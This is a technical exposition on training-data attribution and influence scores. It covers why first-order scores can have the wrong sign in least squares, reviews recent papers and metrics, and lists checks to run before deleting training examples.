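One can test for a finite-step reversal, like the one in the five-point dataset, by gradually reducing the example's weight while keeping the seed and training procedure fixed. If the score has the right sign for a small reduction and the effect reverses only at larger ones, the size of the step caused the reversal, and a better curvature estimate or more seeds won't help.

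If the random seed causes the reversal, the measured effect changes sign from one pair of runs to the next. Averaging over pairs can show the sign of the average effect, but no single score can match the effect in every pair.

Incomplete training is harder to spot. If a model hasn't converged and someone continues training it with one example removed, the test loss may fall because of the extra training rather than the removal. The right comparison is with the same model trained for the same number of extra steps on the full data.

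A poor curvature estimate can reverse the sign of a score even in least squares. In the earlier example with two strongly correlated predictors, the cross-leverage was -0.032, but the dot product of the two inputs was positive. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a common shortcut for language models that ignores curvature and compares gradients directly. In this example, the shortcut would replace the cross-leverage with the dot product, giving every nonzero score for this pair the wrong sign.

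Damping can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Adding 30 to the diagonal entries for the two slopes, where each predictor's sum of squares is 100, changes the cross-leverage from -0.032 to +0.004. Recomputing the score reveals this reversal without retraining, so comparing scores at several levels of damping is a quick first check.

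## Choosing examples to remove from attribution scores

A common way to clean training data is to score every example and delete those ranked most harmful. For a single test prediction in least-squares regression, the scores of those examples are also the most open to doubt.

### The top of a harmful list

The first-order estimate of the change in loss is $2rc_ie_i$. With one test point, $r$ is the same for every training point, so sorting by score means sorting by $|c_ie_i|$. A score that marks a point as harmful is wrong when $|c_ie_i|/(1-h_i)$ exceeds $2|r|$, so the points at the top of the list are also closest to reversal.

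The earlier leverage threshold for a reversal depends only on the score and the current loss. If $D$ is the estimated drop in loss and $L$ is the current loss, a harmful score is wrong when

$$h_i > 1-\frac{D}{4L}$$

If the estimated drop in loss is a tenth of the current loss, removing the point raises the loss only when its leverage is above 0.975. If the estimated drop equals the whole loss, a leverage above 0.75 is enough.

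If all the leverages were equal, the wrong scores would be exactly those above some cut-off in the list. In the five-point dataset with a test label of 4, only the first of the two harmful scores is wrong. If we change the test label to 3.21, which is almost the predicted value, both are wrong, and no single removal lowers the loss.

The examples at the top of the helpful list don't have this problem, because in least squares an example scored as helpful is always helpful. The scores are therefore more reliable for choosing which examples to keep than which to delete.

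Reversals are rare and tiny in large datasets without isolated inputs, so they are mainly a concern for isolated points near the top of the ranked list and for test cases that the model already predicts almost perfectly.

### Scoring against a test set

Most people who clean data care about a whole test set. Let $r_t$ be the test residual for test point t, and $c_{ti}$ the weight of training label i in that prediction. Write $k = e_i/(1-h_i)$ for the training point's residual from the line fitted without it. Removing the point changes prediction t by $-kc_{ti}$, so the total squared error changes by

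$$2kg + k^2q, \qquad g=\sum_t r_tc_{ti}, \qquad q=\sum_t c_{ti}^2$$

According to the first-order estimate, $2e_ig$, the point is harmful when $e_i$ and $g$ have opposite signs. This classification is wrong when $|k|$ exceeds $2|g|/q$.

Take three test points, (4, 3), (6, 4) and (8, 4). The full fit has a total squared error of 1 on them.

| Removed point | $k$ | $g$ | $q$ | First-order estimate | Actual change |
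|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | -1.61 | 0.10 | 0.030 | -0.200 | -0.245 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.062 | +0.264 | +0.375 |
| x = 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.120 | +0.448 | +0.680 |
| x = 9 | -5.00 | 0.64 | 1.056 | -0.512 | +20.000 |

The point at x = 9 is again first on the list of harmful points. Its $|k|$ is 5, which exceeds its cut-off, $2|g|/q$, of 1.21, and deleting it raises the total error from 1 to 21.

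The cut-off shrinks as $g$ shrinks. If the fitted line is the best possible line for the test set, $g$ is zero for every training point, and so is the first-order score. But any removal that changes a test prediction raises the loss by $k^2q$. Near that best fit, the scores are small but not zero, and their signs do little to predict whether full removal raises or lowers the loss.

The training loss is the limiting case. If we use the training points as the test set, $g$ is zero because least squares has already minimized this loss, and $q$ equals $h_i$. Hu and colleagues point out that every score is zero for this target. Removing the point at x = 9 nevertheless raises the squared error on all five points by 25 × 0.92 = 23.0, from 2.16 to 25.16. (The rise comes entirely from the removed point. The error on the other four falls from 2.00 to 0.16.)

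How often does the test-set score have the wrong sign? Suppose the linear model is correct, the labels have independent normal noise of equal variance, and the test set is very large, with inputs distributed like the training inputs. Then $k$ and $g$ are independent, and the wedge argument used for a single test point gives

$$P(\text{wrongly scored harmful}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac12\sqrt{\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}}\right)$$

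This chance equals the leverage-based upper limit for a single test input. In the earlier example with 100 coefficients and 10,000 training points, it is about 1.6% per training point, a hundred times the chance for a typical single test input. A large test set averages out the noise in the test labels, leaving only the small errors in the coefficients to correct, and these are easier to overshoot.

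When leverages are nearly equal, though, most of these wrong scores come from a small $g$, so they are close to zero and rank at the bottom of the harmful list. A point with a wrong score usually needs high leverage to rank near the top, as with the point at x = 9.

A training example's total influence can also be near zero even when its individual effects are large. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) warn in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* that positive and negative influences on different validation examples can cancel. Averaging the absolute values avoids this but loses the sign.

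### Influence near a validation minimum

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) study a similar problem in neural networks in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*. They define the error of an influence method as the probability that, for a random training example, the estimated and true effects on the validation loss have opposite signs.

Their main theorem assumes that the estimates have the right sign on average, both for the truly helpful examples and for the truly harmful ones. It then bounds the sign error by

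$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\mu^2}{R^2}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the highest validation loss within a certain distance of the trained parameters, and $\mu$ is a lower limit on the size of the average estimate in each of the two groups. The bound is smaller when the validation loss is low at the trained parameters and nearby, which is what "flat minimum" means in the paper.

The bound is too weak to be useful. The proof requires $R$ to be at least the full range of the estimates, which is at least $2\mu$ because one group's average is at least $\mu$ above zero and the other's is at least $\mu$ below. So the bound is at least $e^{-1/2}$, or about 61%, which is worse than guessing. The support for flat minima therefore comes from the experiments.

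Ye and colleagues used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two image datasets with labelling mistakes made by human annotators. They tuned a trained model towards a flat minimum of the validation loss and tracked how well influence scores identified the mislabelled images. As tuning went on, the standard scores got worse at this, and the scores of correctly labelled images shrank towards zero. Least squares behaves the same way when $g$ approaches zero.

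Their replacement score drops the first-order term and keeps the second-order one, with the curvature taken from the validation loss. They measured detection by ROC AUC, which is 50% for a random ordering and 100% for a perfect one. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, the results were:

| Method | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's influence function | 65.8% |
| TracIn, which compares gradients during training | 65.7% |
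| GEX, which uses an ensemble of models | 93.3% |
| Standard score at the flat validation minimum | 41.5% |
| Replacement score at the flat validation minimum | 96.5% |

The replacement score also had the highest ROC AUC on the other versions, although GEX had higher average precision on CIFAR-100N.

But the replacement score is always positive, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, so by their own definition it has the wrong sign for every harmful example. It can rank examples but can't separate helpful ones from harmful ones. The detection task doesn't test the sign of a removal effect either, since keeping a mislabeled point can still be better than removing it. Some of the success may also come from tuning the model on clean validation labels, which will tend to make its predictions differ from wrong training labels.

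### Keeping both terms

Heo and colleagues keep the first-order term and add the second-order one. In least squares, their estimate for removing a group $S$ is

$$\sum_t\left(2r_ta_t+a_t^2\right), \qquad a_t=\sum_{i\in S}c_{ti}e_i$$

Multiplying out $a_t^2$ gives a term for each pair of removed points. The term is positive if the two removals move the test predictions in similar directions, and negative if they move them in mostly opposite directions. The estimated benefit of deleting many near-duplicates that all look harmful is therefore smaller than the sum of their scores.

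For a single point, this reduces to $2e_ig+e_i^2q$, which includes the curvature of the loss but no leverage correction. With the training loss as the target, it gives +0.147 for the point at x = 9. The sign is now right, but the actual rise is 23.0, which is 156 times larger. On the three test points, it gives -0.343, which still has the wrong sign.

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining for six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits; similar small networks on clothing images, concrete strength data and Parkinson's disease data; and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 images. For each combination, they removed 50 groups in turn, retraining from scratch each time. Each group, usually of 400 examples, consisted of a randomly chosen example and those with the most similar model outputs. They grouped similar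 examples because sums of individual scores are known to estimate the effect of removing such groups poorly.

In all six cases, the new estimate had a higher rank correlation with the actual change in average test loss than the first-order sum did, by up to 0.67. The first-order sum did well on handwritten digits, but its correlation was near zero in the harder cases.

They also used the method to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. This meant adding examples instead of removing them, which flips the sign of the first-order term but not of the second-order one. From about 270,000 instruction-following examples, each method picked 13,534 for each of seven tasks. The scores below are averages over five random seeds:

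| Selection method | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 63.00 |
| First-order influence | 19.35 | 57.31 |
| First-order plus interaction term | 52.69 | 66.85 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 41.83 | 61.17 |
| Hidden-state similarity (RDS+) | 58.44 | 61.09 |
| Text-embedding similarity (NV-Embed) | 57.97 | 61.82 |

Picking the examples with the best first-order scores did worse than picking at random on six of the seven tasks. The second and third rows differ only in the interaction term, so redundancy among the top-scoring examples probably explains much of the failure. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, first-order selection took most of its examples from a few classes when the budget was small, while the corrected method spread its choices across classes as evenly as random selection did.

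These results are good evidence against choosing the top-ranked examples on a first-order list and removing them as a batch. They don't show how often individual scores have the wrong sign, because the retraining comparison reports only rank correlations, and the language-model test measures only the finished models.

### What the Linear Datamodeling Score can show

Papers on attribution often support a new method with its Linear Datamodeling Score, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. To compute it, researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the training data, all the same size (often half the data). They predict each retrained model's output on a test case by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The metric is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test cases.

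Hu and colleagues object that this assumes the effects of examples add up, which is false even in linear regression. They ask whether a higher score means better attribution or just a closer match to a possibly flawed assumption.

The five-point dataset shows that this can matter. We can fit a line to each of its ten three-point subsets and compare the predictions at x = 6. Exact leave-one-out effects, the best possible answer for single removals, have a rank correlation of 0.88 with the actual predictions. First-order estimates also have a correlation of 0.88, although the one for x = 9 is 12.5 times too small. Overstating the exact effect for x = 0 as 0.10 instead of 0.03 raises the correlation to 0.89. No set of fixed scores can reach 1, because the best ordering of the other four points depends on whether x = 9 is in the subset.

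The metric also can't be used to check whether individual scores have the right sign. Because the subsets are all the same size, adding one constant to every example's score adds the same amount to every predicted output and leaves their ranking unchanged. A large enough constant would make every example scored as harmful appear helpful without affecting the metric.

The error introduced by the additive assumption depends on the data. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) fitted models that predict the outcome of training on any subset. In a reasoning task designed so that some data sources were redundant and others were useful only in combination, allowing for interactions cut the prediction error by 89% compared with an additive model. The gain was smaller in a test of fine-tuning on facts, where the share of variance explained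 rose from 0.579 to 0.668.

Adding up scores can work well for random groups. In *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026), first-order sums ranked random groups accurately in three models, although the reference was the proximal response function of Bae and colleagues instead of retraining. The sums were less accurate about the size of each group's effect. For a logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, the typical $R^2$ was 0.891 after a correction that rescaled each group's estimate, and lower without it. The examples at the top of a harmful list are less like a random group than like the groups of similar examples on which Heo and colleagues found that sums did badly, so a high Linear Datamodeling Score is weak support for deleting them together.

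The metric is still useful for comparing methods, because it tests them against real retraining. *RL-IF* (2026), on reinforcement learning, reasonably describes it as a measure of how well scores work as a linear proxy for collective influence. Li and colleagues found that, for all but one of the methods they compared, the metric agreed closely with a test that needs much less computation. That test takes one training step on the examples that a method ranks as most helpful and measures how much the probability of the target text rises. It doesn't use the examples ranked as most harmful, so it can't detect the reversals discussed here.

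Random variation in training also lowers scores, so comparing them between papers requires care. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that when results are averaged over $R$ training runs per subset, the remaining variation divides the Pearson correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance due to retraining divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a typical $\lambda$ was 3.43. At that value, the correlation would be about 23% too low with five runs per subset, and a single run would more than halve it. The paper gives a correction that needs as few as two runs per subset.

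### Checks before deleting anything

Choosing examples to remove requires knowing whether the score measures a prediction or a loss, and what its sign means. If it measures a loss, scoring a training example against its own loss shows which sign means "helpful", because removing an example in least squares never lowers its own loss. Scores that are positive by construction, such as the replacement score from Ye and colleagues, can't identify harmful points by their sign.

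The next step is to compare the estimated drop with the current loss. This requires a score in units of loss, so an influence in Koh and Liang's form must first be divided by minus the number of training points. Squared error and log loss can't fall below zero, so an estimated drop larger than the current loss must be wrong in size and may be wrong in sign.

An uncorrected score can pass this check and still be wrong, as the score for x = 9 does at a test input of 6. Dividing the estimate by $1-h_i$ first makes that score clearly fail. In least squares with one test point, a reversal is impossible if the corrected estimate of the drop in loss is no larger than the current loss. This guarantee doesn't extend to a test set, because reweighting the point can reduce the total loss by at most $g^2/q$, which may be far less than the total loss. For a test set, it is better to calculate $2kg+k^2q$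 directly.

Leverage needs a separate check, because an isolated point can have a small residual and an unremarkable attribution score. Myrtakis and colleagues compared, on image and tabular data, four warning signals computed from influence scores. One of them, an example's influence on its own loss, was good at finding randomly mislabelled examples, but none of the four could find anomalous inputs.

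The most direct check is to remove the flagged points and refit the model. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), a full evaluation by retraining typically takes hundreds or thousands of runs. Checking one proposed deletion takes far fewer, though a neural network needs to be retrained with several random seeds. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses an established test of this kind, which counts how many of the most influential examples must be removed before a given prediction flips.

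The comparison should use test data that was not used to compute the scores, because otherwise the deletions may only fit the model to the test set. It should also include a model trained after deleting the same number of examples at random.

If the refit is worse, the list may still contain points worth removing, so it helps to try removing the top few one at a time. Deleting both flagged points, x = 9 and x = 0, raises the total error on the three test points from 1 to 10.3. Deleting only x = 0, the second on the list, lowers it to 0.76.
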